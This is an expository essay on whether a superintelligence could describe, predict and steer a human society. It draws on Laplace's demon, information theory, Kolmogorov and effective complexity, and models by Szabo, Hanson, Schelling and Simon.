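# Whether a Superintelligence Could Understand and Control Human Society

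## What it would mean to understand and control a society

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that is far better than any human or human organisation at almost all cognitive tasks, though it must still obey physical law. Some people who write about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) expect that such a system could work out how a human society runs and then move it towards whatever goal the system had. Others think that societies are too intricate or too changeable for any mind to model, and that much of the knowledge that keeps them going is spread across millions of people. The disagreement draws on economics, physics and the theory of computation, and parts of it are older than the computer. Vague language makes it worse, because people who say that a machine could or could not "understand" a society may mean achievements as different as taking a census, developing a theory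 of history or forecasting an election.

### Superintelligence in two strengths

Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he knew of no single standard definition of superintelligence. He defined it as a system better at every cognitive task than any human, and probably than all humans combined.

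*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, defines superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or with arbitrarily large amounts of computing power, memory and bandwidth, limited only by the laws of physics. If such a system cannot do something, no weaker system can either, so a proof of impossibility applies to every AI system that anyone might build. Proof that it could do something is much less informative about real systems, which may be far less capable.

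The modest version requires only that the system be much better than today's best organisations. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, compares a superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. That group is roughly the size of a whole research field or a large corporation. To qualify, the system must reliably beat it on virtually any task, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The paper adds that such a system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

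Both definitions rule out a mind that knows everything, so a proof that no such mind can exist settles less than it seems to. One reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, the LessWrong copy of Heninger and Johnson's essay, complained in the comments that ability could go well beyond the human level even if nothing ever becomes omniscient. The current dispute is about how far beyond it ability could go, and how much of that extra ability would apply to running societies.

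### Laplace's intelligence

The standard picture of complete knowledge comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In his 1814 *Essay on probabilities*, he imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and that could calculate from this knowledge. For such an intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", past or future. Laplace included people in this claim, arguing that even the freest will does not act without a motive that determines it. On this view, a society is in principle as calculable as the solar system.

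In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) distinguish three powers of Laplace's intelligence. It observes the exact present state of a system, x₀, without error. It knows the true rule, f_t, that carries any state forward by a time t. And it can calculate f_t(x₀), the state at time t, as fast as it likes. If it lost any one of these powers, it could no longer predict perfectly. In chaotic systems, where small errors grow quickly, a tiny error in x₀ is enough to spoil a prediction, and Frigg and colleagues argue that a tiny error in f_t can make predictions even worse.

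Heninger and Johnson's physics-limited superintelligence is much weaker than Laplace's. They define it as having all the computation it needs, but it still has to measure the world with real instruments and discover the laws for itself.

Laplace called the human mind "infinitely removed" from this ideal. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, goes further in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) and calls the all-knowing intelligence a straw man that Laplace set up to argue that people are ignorant of most causes and so need probability. Laplace's passage also gives the intelligence no means of changing what it observes.

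### Describing, explaining, predicting, steering

The debate conflates at least four tasks: describing, explaining, predicting and steering. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) defines the first three. Describing means summarising data compactly, explaining means saying what causes what, and predicting means stating the value of something not yet observed. Steering means acting to bring about a chosen outcome. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the next.

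IEEE Spectrum's *How to Measure a City's Metabolism* describes Greater London by its flows, with 7 million metric tons of food going in and 26 million metric tons of garbage coming out each year. These totals do not show why the food arrives or what would stop it. A correlation does not establish a cause either. *Surveying the Environmental Footprint*, a review of what cities eat, reports that organic waste from urban food rises strongly with a city's wealth, but this could be because richer households throw more away, because restaurants do, or for some other reason.

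Geologists can explain why earthquakes happen: plates lock against each other, strain builds up and a fault eventually slips. But they cannot predict the day an earthquake will happen.

Prediction without a true explanation sounds stranger, but Shmueli gives the mathematics of it. The average squared error of a forecast is the sum of three parts:

expected error = irreducible noise + bias² + estimation variance

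Bias is the error that comes from using the wrong model, and estimation variance is the error that comes from fitting a model to a limited sample. Suppose that bread sales in a town depend on twenty things, and a baker has sixty days of records. The true model has twenty coefficients, and sixty days of records are too few to estimate them well. A crude rule that uses only the day of the week and last week's sales has more bias because it is wrong about the causes, but its variance is so much lower that it may well forecast better. Someone who wants to explain sales tries to eliminate bias, while a forecaster will accept some bias if the total error falls.

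Laplace's favourite example of successful prediction shows that people can predict something without being able to control it. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were a single body and predicted that it would return in late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then accounted for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn and calculated that the comet would pass closest to the Sun near the start of April 1759. It did so within weeks of that date, but nobody could have changed its course.

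The reverse also happens. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that people cope with weather less by forecasting it than by being able to handle whatever comes. A house with a sound roof and a thermostat stays at twenty degrees through storms no one foresaw.

Some writers use one word for two of the tasks. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define intelligence as whatever does the work of predicting and steering. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this builds the conclusion into the premise. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and steering needs feedback, memory, actuators and persistent goals as well as a forecast. That warning about the definition is fair, but Yudkowsky and Soares do distinguish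 predicting from steering. They say that good predictors with the same information converge on the same answers, because there is one reality to check them against, while two equally skilled generals may steer towards opposite ends. They also argue that the tasks are hard to separate in practice, since serious prediction takes experiments, which someone has to plan and run.

### Bits, entropy and compression

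Claims about how "complex" a society is need a unit. A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely options, such as the fall of a fair coin. Twenty bits settle a choice among 2²⁰ options, a little over a million. Where the options are not equally likely, an outcome of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so that a surprise carries more information than an expected result. Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced into the theory of communication in 1948, is the average over all outcomes:

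H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47.

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend scoring forecasters with the same logarithm, applied to the probability they gave to what actually happened. This rewards honest probabilities and gives the same total whether one asks a big question or splits it into smaller ones. A forecaster who gave 80 percent to the actual result loses 0.32 bits, and one who gave 50 percent loses a full bit. On the biased coin, a forecaster who knows only the odds loses at least 0.47 bits a toss on average, because entropy sets the minimum for prediction as well as for storage.

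Compression means finding a shorter description. It is lossless if one can recover the original exactly. The string ABABABABABABABABABAB has twenty letters, but "AB ten times" describes it exactly. If coin flips had determined each letter, there would usually be no shorter description, and no lossless code could store such strings in fewer than twenty bits each on average.

Lossy compression keeps only what matters for some purpose. A photograph of twelve million pixels, at three bytes a pixel, takes up 36 million bytes. A lossless format can shrink the file somewhat, because neighbouring pixels tend to look alike. JPEG often gets it down to a tenth or less by permanently discarding fine detail that the eye hardly notices. How much detail can be discarded depends on what the picture is for. A thumbnail of a crowded square is enough to count the buses but not to recognise a face. Whether a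 society has a short description likewise depends on whether the description must be lossless and, if not, what it is for.

### A city of one million

A hypothetical city of a million people can illustrate most of the arguments. Its residents must eat every day, and a year from now they will vote yes or no in a referendum.

In 1965 the engineer Abel Wolman worked out the flows through a hypothetical American city of one million, like ours. According to CityLab (2017), he calculated that each inhabitant produced 120 gallons of sewage and four pounds of refuse a day, which comes to about 2,000 short tons of refuse for the whole city. London gives a rough guide to how much food such a city needs. It had a little over seven million people at around the time of the IEEE Spectrum figures, so each of them accounted for about a metric ton of food a year. At that rate, our city would need between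 2,500 and 3,000 metric tons a day, nearly all of it brought in from outside.

How much information a description of the vote needs depends on its purpose. Suppose for round numbers that everybody votes. A full record of who voted which way takes at most a million bits (125,000 bytes), far less than the photograph. The count of yes votes takes 20 bits, and the winner takes one. But even a small description can be very hard to obtain. Predicting next year's winner, a single bit, may take more effort than collecting the million bits that record last year's ballots.

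Fully understanding this city would require describing, explaining and predicting it. The description would cover every stock of food, lorry, debt, friendship and opinion that affects meals or votes. The explanations would have to cover what-if questions, such as what would happen to the price of bread if the main bridge closed. The predictions would cover tomorrow's demand in each shop and each ballot in a year's time, so they would have to account for strikes, scandals and harvests that have not happened yet.

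Even a much more modest ambition runs into gaps in the data that more data of the same kind will not fill, a problem Dominitz and Manski (2025) consider basic in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. American election polls often have response rates below 2 percent. A pollster who contacts ten times as many people at that rate gets ten times as many answers, but still does not know how the people who did not respond differ from those who did. Finding out would take a different kind of data, or an assumption that may be false. Dominitz and Manski see no sign so far that current AI will handle this better than people do, though this is a judgement about current methods, not a proof about every possible mind. Collecting different data may also do harm. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) object that predicting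 behaviour at scale requires carrying observations from one part of people's lives into another, which erodes the trust that depends on keeping those parts separate.

Full control goes beyond understanding. It would mean that the controller could bring about any physically possible outcome and maintain it despite storms, strikes and rivals. It could supply every household with whatever diet it chose, every day. It could choose the result of the referendum today, including the margin, and make it happen. This would require money, vehicles, laws and a way to reach voters, as well as knowledge of what each of its possible acts would cause. Dominitz and Manski's problem is harder here, because no one can observe how a voter who saw one advertisement would have voted after seeing the other.

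Neither Heninger and Johnson nor Genewein and colleagues credit a superintelligence with anything like this. The useful question is how far short of it a controller can fall and still get its way. A city of a million people is fed every day although nobody in it understands the whole food supply, and a campaign can decide a close referendum by shifting three voters in a hundred without knowing who they are. A planner can see and correct mistakes in the food supply because the task repeats daily, but a referendum happens once, with opponents working for the other result and voters who can read the forecasts.

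### How the dispute arose

Ludwig von Mises attacked central economic planning in 1920, Oskar Lange defended it in 1936, and Friedrich Hayek published "The Use of Knowledge in Society" in 1945. Karl Popper published his case against planned societies in 1957, which Weinert (2016), in *Laplace's Demon*, links to the debate over Laplace. I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. Writing on advanced AI since the 2000s includes work by Ray Kurzweil (2005), Yudkowsky's debate with Robin Hanson (2008), and work by Nick Bostrom (2014) and Nick Szabo, who introduced the question of society's shortest description. Heninger and Johnson published in 2023, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in 2024 and 2025, and Dominitz and Manski in September 2025, the same month as Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The Future of Life Institute published its call for a ban on developing superintelligence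 in October 2025. Genewein and colleagues and Trivedi and colleagues published in June 2026, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* appeared in August 2026.

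## Whether society has a short description

Entropy measures a source with known odds, such as a coin. Human society has happened only once, and nobody knows what the odds were. Anyone who claims that this one society is too intricate to describe compactly needs a measure that works for single objects. The usual one is Kolmogorov complexity: the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the object and then stops. The object has to be a string of symbols, for example a complete record of our city on one day. The computer scientist Nick Szabo (1996), in *Introduction to Algorithmic Information Theory*, writes the definition as

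K(x) = min |p| such that U(p) = x

where x is the string, p is a program, |p| is its length and U is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program.

### The shortest program

*Randomness and Mathematical Proof* (Chaitin, 1975) gives a series of twenty binary digits, 01101100110111100010, that follows no evident rule. The shortest way to communicate the series is probably to give it in full.

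The digits of pi look as patternless as Chaitin's series, yet a program of a few hundred characters can print a million of them, or a billion with one number changed. A million digits from a fair ten-sided die would take about 3.3 million bits to describe, because each digit carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits and there is almost certainly no rule behind them. An ordinary file compressor shrinks both sets of digits to about the same size. So a record can look irreducible to everyone who examines it and still have a short description that nobody has found.

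Changing the programming language changes the measure by at most a fixed number of bits. A program in one language will run in another if it comes with an interpreter, whose length doesn't depend on the string. For a string of twenty digits, the interpreter could be much longer than the rest of the program, but its length hardly matters next to the record of a whole city.

Most long strings have no short description, which can be proved by counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be compressed by more than k bits. With k = 20, that is fewer than one in a million, even if the strings are a billion bits long.

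Most strings are incompressible, but this does not imply that society is, because the counting argument applies to strings picked at random from all possible ones. A list of a city's addresses, jobs and bus routes has a good deal of repetition because it comes from people who live in families, obey the same laws and copy one another.

There is also no general method for finding the shortest description of a string. Running every program in order of length until one prints the string doesn't work, because some programs run forever and no procedure can always tell which ones. No other method works either. Suppose a program of one million bits could calculate K for any string. A slightly longer program, of 1,001,000 bits say, could then go through all strings in order, calculate K for each and print the first one whose K is at least two million. But by definition, no program shorter than two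 million bits can print that string. So no such million-bit program can exist, and the same reasoning rules out one of any other length.

This applies to a superintelligence too, but hardly hinders it. A planner needs a good description, not necessarily the shortest, and any description that compresses the record gives an upper bound on K. Lower bounds are harder to prove. Chaitin showed that nobody can prove a given number to be random, because for any fixed set of axioms there is a level of complexity that no particular string can be proved to exceed. So someone who claims that the full record of a society has no short description cannot prove it from the record. They have to argue from how the record came about, as people do when they trust that a die follows no hidden rule.

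### Szabo's argument

Szabo argued in that way in "The irreducible complexity of society" (2006). He wanted to give a mathematical form to Friedrich Hayek's view that the knowledge an economy runs on exists only in scattered pieces. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Some things have no description much shorter than themselves.
2. The physical world is full of them. The jostling of molecules in the air and the quantum mechanics of chemical reactions make conditions differ from place to place, and medicine is full of local peculiarities that only a few specialists know, and then incompletely.
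3. People would add more even if production and physical needs were simple, because rivals gain from being hard to guess (as in penny-matching games) and may share information that is false or incomplete.
4. Perfectly honest and altruistic people would still specialise, because a society whose members know different things is worth more to them than one whose members all know the same things.
5. The resulting knowledge is far more than one brain can hold, increasingly so as a society gets richer, and language and pictures can carry only part of it from one brain to another. Much of it is tacit, which means that people use it but cannot put it fully into words.
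6. So no person or small group can fully understand a society or plan it in detail.

These limits on memory and language are human ones. A machine may have far more memory than a brain and can copy its memory exactly to another machine. But it must first get the knowledge from people, and the limits of language still apply to that step unless the machine can learn what people know by watching them.

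Szabo's conclusion about planning also depends on a premise he did not list, that a planner needs the detail. Several readers challenged this premise in the comments under the essay.

One of them also caught a bad example. Szabo had cited protein folding, the process by which a chain of amino acids takes up its shape, as a case of irreducible quantum complexity. The reader answered that the sequence of amino acids is enough to specify the problem, so solving it takes a lot of computation (its logical depth) but not much information. Szabo struck out the example. DeepMind's AlphaFold system has since learned to predict the shapes of many proteins from their sequences. This doesn't refute the rest of his list, but it shows how easily people can mistake an unsolved problem for one without a compact solution.

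### Gases, atoms and voters

The same reader pointed out that the gas laws work even though a gas is full of irreducible detail. A litre of air at room temperature holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a full classical description would give at least six numbers for each, three for position and three for velocity. An engineer can calculate the pressure from just the volume, the temperature and the amount of gas.

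Another reader thought economics benefits in the same way, because aggregate descriptions become more accurate as people and transactions are added. He said that chip designers reduce quantum mechanics to reliable formulas, and that an economist can study how computers affect productivity without knowing circuit design.

Szabo replied that these reductions are lossy and serve only certain purposes. Physicists can predict how fast a large group of radioactive atoms will decay, but not when a particular atom will. Someone who needs random numbers for a cipher wants the part that the decay law leaves out. In other cases, such as the weather, the aggregates are also hard to predict. He expected societies to be harder to predict than the weather, since people act strategically and sometimes randomise on purpose. He was not convinced by the chip example, because future productivity depends on how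 long chips will keep improving, which circuit engineers' knowledge helps to settle. He accepted that observers sometimes find long-run social regularities. He also thought that courts compress social reality better than social scientists do, by working out the facts of one case at a time and slowly building precedent.

Both sides are right about some aggregates, and a little statistics shows which. Averages get more reliable with numbers if people vary independently. If each of our city's million voters were a fair coin, the yes share would typically miss 50 percent by 0.05 of a percentage point. But voters follow the same news. For N voters whose votes each have variance σ², with a correlation of ρ between any two of them,

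variance of the average = σ² × [1/N + ρ(1 − 1/N)]

If voters' choices have a correlation of only 0.01, the typical error is about five percentage points, a hundred times larger than if they chose independently, and adding another hundred million voters would not reduce it. People's appetites for bread are closer to independent, which is one reason bakers can predict how much to bake.

Correlation makes the ballots slightly easier to compress, because each vote gives some information about the others, but it makes the total harder to predict. A forecaster who could measure the shared influence in advance would recover most of the lost accuracy. Szabo's argument therefore works only if such influences are usually hidden or too many to track. He gives reasons to believe this but no data.

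### How many bits for how much error

Neither Szabo nor his critics said which errors would matter. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, makes the question exact. It gives the smallest number of bits, R, that will describe something with an average error of at most D:

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all descriptions with average error ≤ D

Here X is the original, X̂ is the version someone reconstructs from the description, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If our voters are independent and evenly split, and we measure error as the share of ballots the record gets wrong, the formula becomes R(D) = 1 − H(D) bits per voter, where H(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D.

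| What the record must get right | Bits for one million voters |
|---|---|
| Every ballot | 1,000,000 |
| 99 ballots in 100 | 919,000 |
| 90 ballots in 100 | 531,000 |
| 75 ballots in 100 | 189,000 |
| The exact number of yes votes | 20 |
| The yes share, to within one percentage point | 6 |
| The winner | 1 |

Tolerating more wrong ballots shortens the description somewhat, but changing what counts as an error shortens it far more. Describing a single number more precisely also takes few extra bits. If the number follows a bell curve, as a shop's daily bread sales roughly might, halving the typical error takes one more bit.

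The standard theory assumes a source with known probabilities, which is again a problem because society has happened only once. *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data* describes a version that avoids this by using Kolmogorov complexity. Each object gets its own curve, which shows how short a program can be if its output only has to come within a given distance of the object. Nobody can compute the curve exactly, for the reason already given, but the paper approximates it by using the output size of an ordinary compressor in place of K, and tests this in four experiments on lossy compression and on removing noise from data. In principle the same could be done with the records of a city, but somebody would first have to define the "distance" between two cities, which is most of the difficulty. A food planner and a campaign manager would define it differently, and a planner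 who doesn't yet know next year's problem can't be sure which details are safe to throw away.

*AI Needs Us?*, a forum post, applies Kolmogorov complexity to superintelligence. It argues that the shortest program for a human life may be as long as the life itself, so an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would keep humans around to observe. That may be true of a lossless record, but few purposes require one. The post concedes that a coarse model would be good enough for routine tasks, but replies that a small innovation or cultural shift could make the model inaccurate, and that statistical proxies miss rare events that matter. This is its better argument, because a low average error can hide one enormous mistake. An error measure that penalised such mistakes heavily would increase the number of bits the model needs, though how much depends on how many kinds of rare event there are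 and whether anything in the present would help predict them.

### The length of the regularities

Kolmogorov complexity is an awkward measure of how complicated a society is because noise scores highest. A million coin flips score far higher than a million digits of pi, though they contain nothing to understand. The physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd instead proposed effective complexity, which is the length of a highly compressed description of a thing's regularities alone.

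To separate regularities from noise, they imagine the thing as one member of an ensemble, a set of possible things that share its regularities and differ in their accidental features. A description then has two parts: the ensemble, and the address of this particular member within it. Gell-Mann (2001), in *Simplicity and Complexity*, compares them to a computer program and the data that someone feeds into it. The total length is

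K(E) + H(E)

where K(E) is the length of the shortest description of the ensemble and H(E) is its entropy, the average number of bits that an address takes. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) turns this into a formal definition. A good theory of the data is an ensemble of which the data are a typical member, and whose total length is not much more than the length of the shortest description of the data. The effective complexity is the K(E) of the simplest good theory.

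In our city's referendum, the simplest theory is that everyone flips a fair coin. It takes a few dozen bits to write down and leaves a million bits of address. Now suppose the city has a thousand neighbourhoods of a thousand voters, each with its own leaning. Five bits can record a leaning about as precisely as a thousand votes can determine it, so listing them all takes about 5,000 bits. If neighbourhoods typically differ from the city's average by ten percentage points, the list shortens the description of the ballots by about 29,000 bits, far more than its own length. If they typically differ by two points, it shortens that description by only about 1,200 bits, and the best description leaves the neighbourhoods out. So the effective complexity of the vote is about 5,000 bits in the first case and close to zero in the second, although a full list of the ballots takes nearly a million bits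 in both.

Gell-Mann considered the United States tax code, Japanese culture and large multinational corporations complex in this sense. He attributed most of the effective complexity around us to "frozen accidents", chance events whose results go on producing regularities long afterwards. His example from biology is that living things use right-handed sugars and left-handed amino acids, though the mirror images would apparently have worked as well. Society has many frozen accidents too, such as which side of the road people drive on. No general theory implies them, so an observer has to learn them one at a time.

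What counts as a regularity still depends on the observer, as *Measuring complexity* (2019) also notes. Gell-Mann liked to illustrate complexity with the patterns on neckties and ignored the soup stains, but he admitted that a dry cleaner would care about the stains instead. So effective complexity doesn't give society a single number either.

Szabo's argument about specialised knowledge is much stronger than his argument about physics. Molecular jostling and quantum chance add enormously to K but very little to effective complexity, and a planner can ignore most of them for the same reason that an engineer ignores molecules. The specialised knowledge of millions of people does add to effective complexity, since much of it consists of regularities, such as which supplier is reliable or how a particular machine behaves in the cold.

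### Storing what eight billion people remember

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that a normal adult retains somewhat more than a billion bits of information from a lifetime of experience. He drew on experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and took a test minutes or days later. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains that the tests often used true/false or multiple-choice questions to detect even vague memories, and often compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material. Landauer divided the amount that people remembered by the time they had spent on it, and got about two bits per second for every kind of material. He extended this rate over a lifetime to get his total, and his other methods gave similar figures.

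A billion bits is 125 megabytes. For eight billion people:

10⁹ bits × 8 × 10⁹ people = 8 × 10¹⁸ bits = 10¹⁸ bytes

This is one exabyte, which would fit on 50,000 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. If the estimate is roughly right, lack of storage would not prevent a superintelligence from holding the contents of human memory.

Merkle considers Landauer's figure accurate only to within a factor of ten or so, and the figure leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, which make up much of tacit knowledge. Landauer (1988) gives another caveat in the paper's title, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. The multiplication counts shared languages, songs and facts once for each person who remembers them, so a compressed record would be smaller. Describing buildings, machines, documents and bodies would add to the total.

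Estimates from brain anatomy are much higher. Merkle cites counts of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each synapse might hold a few bits. At one bit per synapse, eight billion brains would hold between ten thousand and a million exabytes. Storing the top of that range would take fifty billion of the same drives, which is physically possible but beyond any present organisation. Merkle prefers Landauer's approach because the brain is highly redundant, and a synapse may exist without adding to what a person can remember.

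Collecting the data is much harder than storing it. A yes-or-no question yields at most one bit, so extracting a billion bits from one person would take about 158 years at one question every five seconds, nonstop. The person would also keep learning and forgetting things during that time. Phones, cameras and shop tills collect data much faster, but they record behaviour, and somebody still has to infer from it what people know and want.

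A single fibre-optic line could carry the data needed to keep the record current. Each person forms lasting memories at two bits per second, which comes to about two gigabytes per second for all of humanity. But no instrument reads those bits as they form. Even a complete and current record would only describe what people remember, and a planner would still have to work out what they would do if the main bridge closed.

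### Hanson's irreducible detail

In *Irreducible Detail*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that some of the best theories already imply limits on what any general theory that takes little effort to apply could do. He is responding to the expectation that scientists, who keep finding better theories, will eventually predict everything.

Thermodynamics is his clearest case. It lets people predict large-scale features of a system, such as its temperature, but the system's entropy makes its precise state very hard to learn. If thermodynamics is right, no later theory will make this easier.

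Economists can use finance theory to predict a good deal about the overall spread of future returns, but very little about next month's return on one share. The ability to predict such returns would be so valuable that few people can have it, and acquiring it must usually cost more than it earns. He makes a similar argument about innovation. Economists can explain how innovation contributes to growth, but anyone who could cheaply foresee particular inventions would profit from them and make them happen sooner, so there is probably no cheap general way to foresee them.

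There are so many possible codes, and so many ways to look for weaknesses in them, that a single method for breaking them all seems unlikely. Codebreakers instead accumulate knowledge about particular codes. Understanding ecosystems also takes this kind of specific knowledge. Evolution explains why a flower's shape fits the insect that pollinates it, but predicting that shape requires already knowing about the insect.

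Hanson adds intelligence itself to the list. He thinks minds are smart because they contain many tools that each work on some problems, and he doubts that any grand theory will let one AI project suddenly get far ahead of the rest. Since he wrote, single networks trained on huge amounts of text have gained a wide range of abilities without developers building the tools one by one. This counts against his view of how engineers would build intelligent machines, although a network with billions of learned parameters still contains a great deal of detail.

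One commenter objected that the list mixes systems that have a constant, built-in limit on how predictable they are with systems that adapt to a new theory until they are as unpredictable as before. The commenter called the adaptive ones "red queen" systems, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay where she is. Thermodynamics has a built-in limit. Markets adapt, and so do codes, since people replace them once somebody breaks them. Ecosystems also adapt, but more slowly.

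The objection matters for superintelligence because a built-in limit applies equally to every mind, while the unpredictability of an adapting system depends on who else is trying to predict it. Share prices are hard to forecast largely because other traders have already acted on whatever they could foresee. Hanson's argument shows that few traders can have a large advantage, but a single trader could still be far better than everyone else, at least until the others start to copy its trades. Codes protect a weaker party better than markets do, because each bit added to a key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try, unless the attacker finds a flaw in the method. Innovation gives the least protection, because a superintelligence could predict some of next year's inventions by making them itself.

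## Whether a few simple elements can produce social complexity

Simple rules can produce complex behaviour. If people follow a few such rules, and the details of a society result from them, a superintelligence could in principle learn the rules and derive the details. Defenders of this view don't have to identify the rules first, because a society could look irreducible and still have a short description, just as the digits of pi look random but can be generated by a short program.

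### Short rules

Eliezer Yudkowsky took the idea close to its limit in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), where he imagined a program that starts from the laws of physics and simulates the entire universe, including every quantum branch (on one reading of quantum mechanics, each possible outcome of a chance event happens in some branch). The Kolmogorov complexity of the whole, with all its civilisations, art and machines, would be the number of bits needed to write down the true laws, for which 500 is only a guess.

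He was answering a claim that a mind shut off from the world cannot improve itself, because a closed system cannot increase its Kolmogorov complexity. He accepted the mathematics but not the conclusion. A program could run an artificial evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and print the winner. However intricate the winner was, its Kolmogorov complexity would be no greater than the program's length.

A much smaller example fits on paper. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells that all change at once. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so eight yes-or-no entries specify a rule completely, and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight entries as a binary number. In rule 30, a cell becomes black in two cases: its left neighbour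 is black while the cell itself and its right neighbour are white, or its left neighbour is white while at least one of the other two is black. Starting from one black cell (#), the first four steps are:

```
step 0    . . . . # . . . .
step 1    . . . # # # . . .
step 2    . . # # . . # . .
step 3    . # # . # # # # .
step 4    # # . . # . . . #
```

An eight-bit rule and one black cell produce the whole pattern. Further down, the left edge stays regular, but the column beneath the first black cell looks like a series of coin flips.

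### Schelling's neighbourhoods

The economist Thomas Schelling published a social model of this kind in 1971. People of two kinds live on a board, and they move if too few of their neighbours are like them. Suppose that sixteen people live on a board of four by four, and that neighbours are the people directly above, below, left and right. Everyone is content if at least a third of their neighbours are of their own kind, so nobody minds being outnumbered two to one. At each turn, the most outnumbered discontented A trades places with the most outnumbered discontented B. (Schelling had people move to vacant squares instead.)

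```
start        one trade    two trades
A A B B      A A B B      A A B B
B A B A      B A B A      A A B B
A B A B      A A B B      A A B B
A A B B      A A B B      A A B B
```

At the start, the average share of like neighbours is 39 percent, which is more than anyone asks for. But the two people in the middle of the third row have no neighbours of their own kind, so they trade places, and then the two at the ends of the second row do the same. Now everyone is content and the average share is 85 percent. This board needs only two trades because it starts partly sorted, but Schelling also got strong separation from random starts on larger boards.

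The model shows that mild preferences are enough to separate people, but not that they did so in any real city. Until the Supreme Court stopped them in 1948, American courts enforced covenants that barred Black families from buying certain houses, and income differences also separate people. Different short rules can produce the same map but different results under a new housing law. So a planner who finds a short program that reproduces a city's records may still be wrong about what would happen if the law changed.

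### Simon's ant and Simon's building

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). An ant walking home across a beach leaves a winding track that is hard to describe, but the complexity comes from the beach, since the ant is only going round whatever is in its way. Simon thought that people, too, are fairly simple as behaving systems, and that their behaviour looks complicated because their surroundings are.

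He counted much of what people remember as part of their surroundings, which weakens the argument for anyone who wants to predict people's behaviour. The argument moves the detail from the ant to the beach, so predicting the ant's track still requires a map of the beach. For someone in a city, the "beach" is largely other people, what they have built and what they know, including the specialised knowledge on which Szabo based his argument.

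Another of Simon's ideas is more useful to a planner. In "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), he argued that complex systems are often nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. His example was a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Temperatures even out within a room in hours, but between rooms only over days. Someone forecasting the next hour in one room can therefore ignore the other rooms, and someone forecasting the whole building over a week needs only each room's average temperature.

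Treating whole neighbourhoods as single units could greatly reduce the work of forecasting a city. In a city of a million people, there are about a trillion links through which one person could directly influence another. If the city consists of a thousand neighbourhoods of a thousand people each, about a billion of these links lie within neighbourhoods, and there are only about a million links from one whole neighbourhood to another. A forecast of the city's slow changes might need only the million links between neighbourhoods.

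The method fails when influence spreads between groups as fast as within them. In March 2023, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, after warnings spread through messages and social media. A forecaster who treated each group of depositors as nearly separate would have failed to predict the run.

### Rules, starting conditions and accidents

A short rule is only part of the description of a history:

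bits for the history ≈ bits for the rules + bits for the starting conditions + bits for the accidents

Suppose rule 30 runs on a row of a million cells, each initially coloured black or white by a coin flip. Describing the rule takes 8 bits, and describing the starting row takes a million. If one cell in a thousand also changes colour at random at every step, recording which cells changed takes about 11,400 bits per step. After 88 steps, that record is longer than the description of the starting row, while the rule still takes 8 bits.

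Yudkowsky's essay makes the same point about planets. A program that prints the whole universe needs only the laws of physics, but one that prints only the Earth must also specify where the Earth is among everything those laws produce. He thought that locating it among all the quantum branches would take about as much information as listing the positions of its atoms. A few million random changes to his artificial evolution would also greatly increase its Kolmogorov complexity. So the universe may have a very short description even though a single society in it does not, and a planner would have to get the missing information by observation.

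How much the planner needs to know depends on the question. Schelling's rule is enough to predict that the two kinds of people will separate, but predicting which side of the board each kind will end up on also requires knowing the starting position.

### Programs that take too long

A short program may also be too slow to be useful. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this, logical depth, which is the running time that a near-shortest program needs to produce an object:

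depthₛ(x) = min {running time of p, over all p such that U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s}

Allowing s extra bits keeps the measure from depending on a program that is one bit shorter than another but takes a century longer to run. A record of coin flips is shallow, because a near-shortest program can print it directly. A complete table of the best moves in chess endings with seven pieces is deep. It fills many terabytes, and a fairly short program can generate it, but only through a huge amount of computation.

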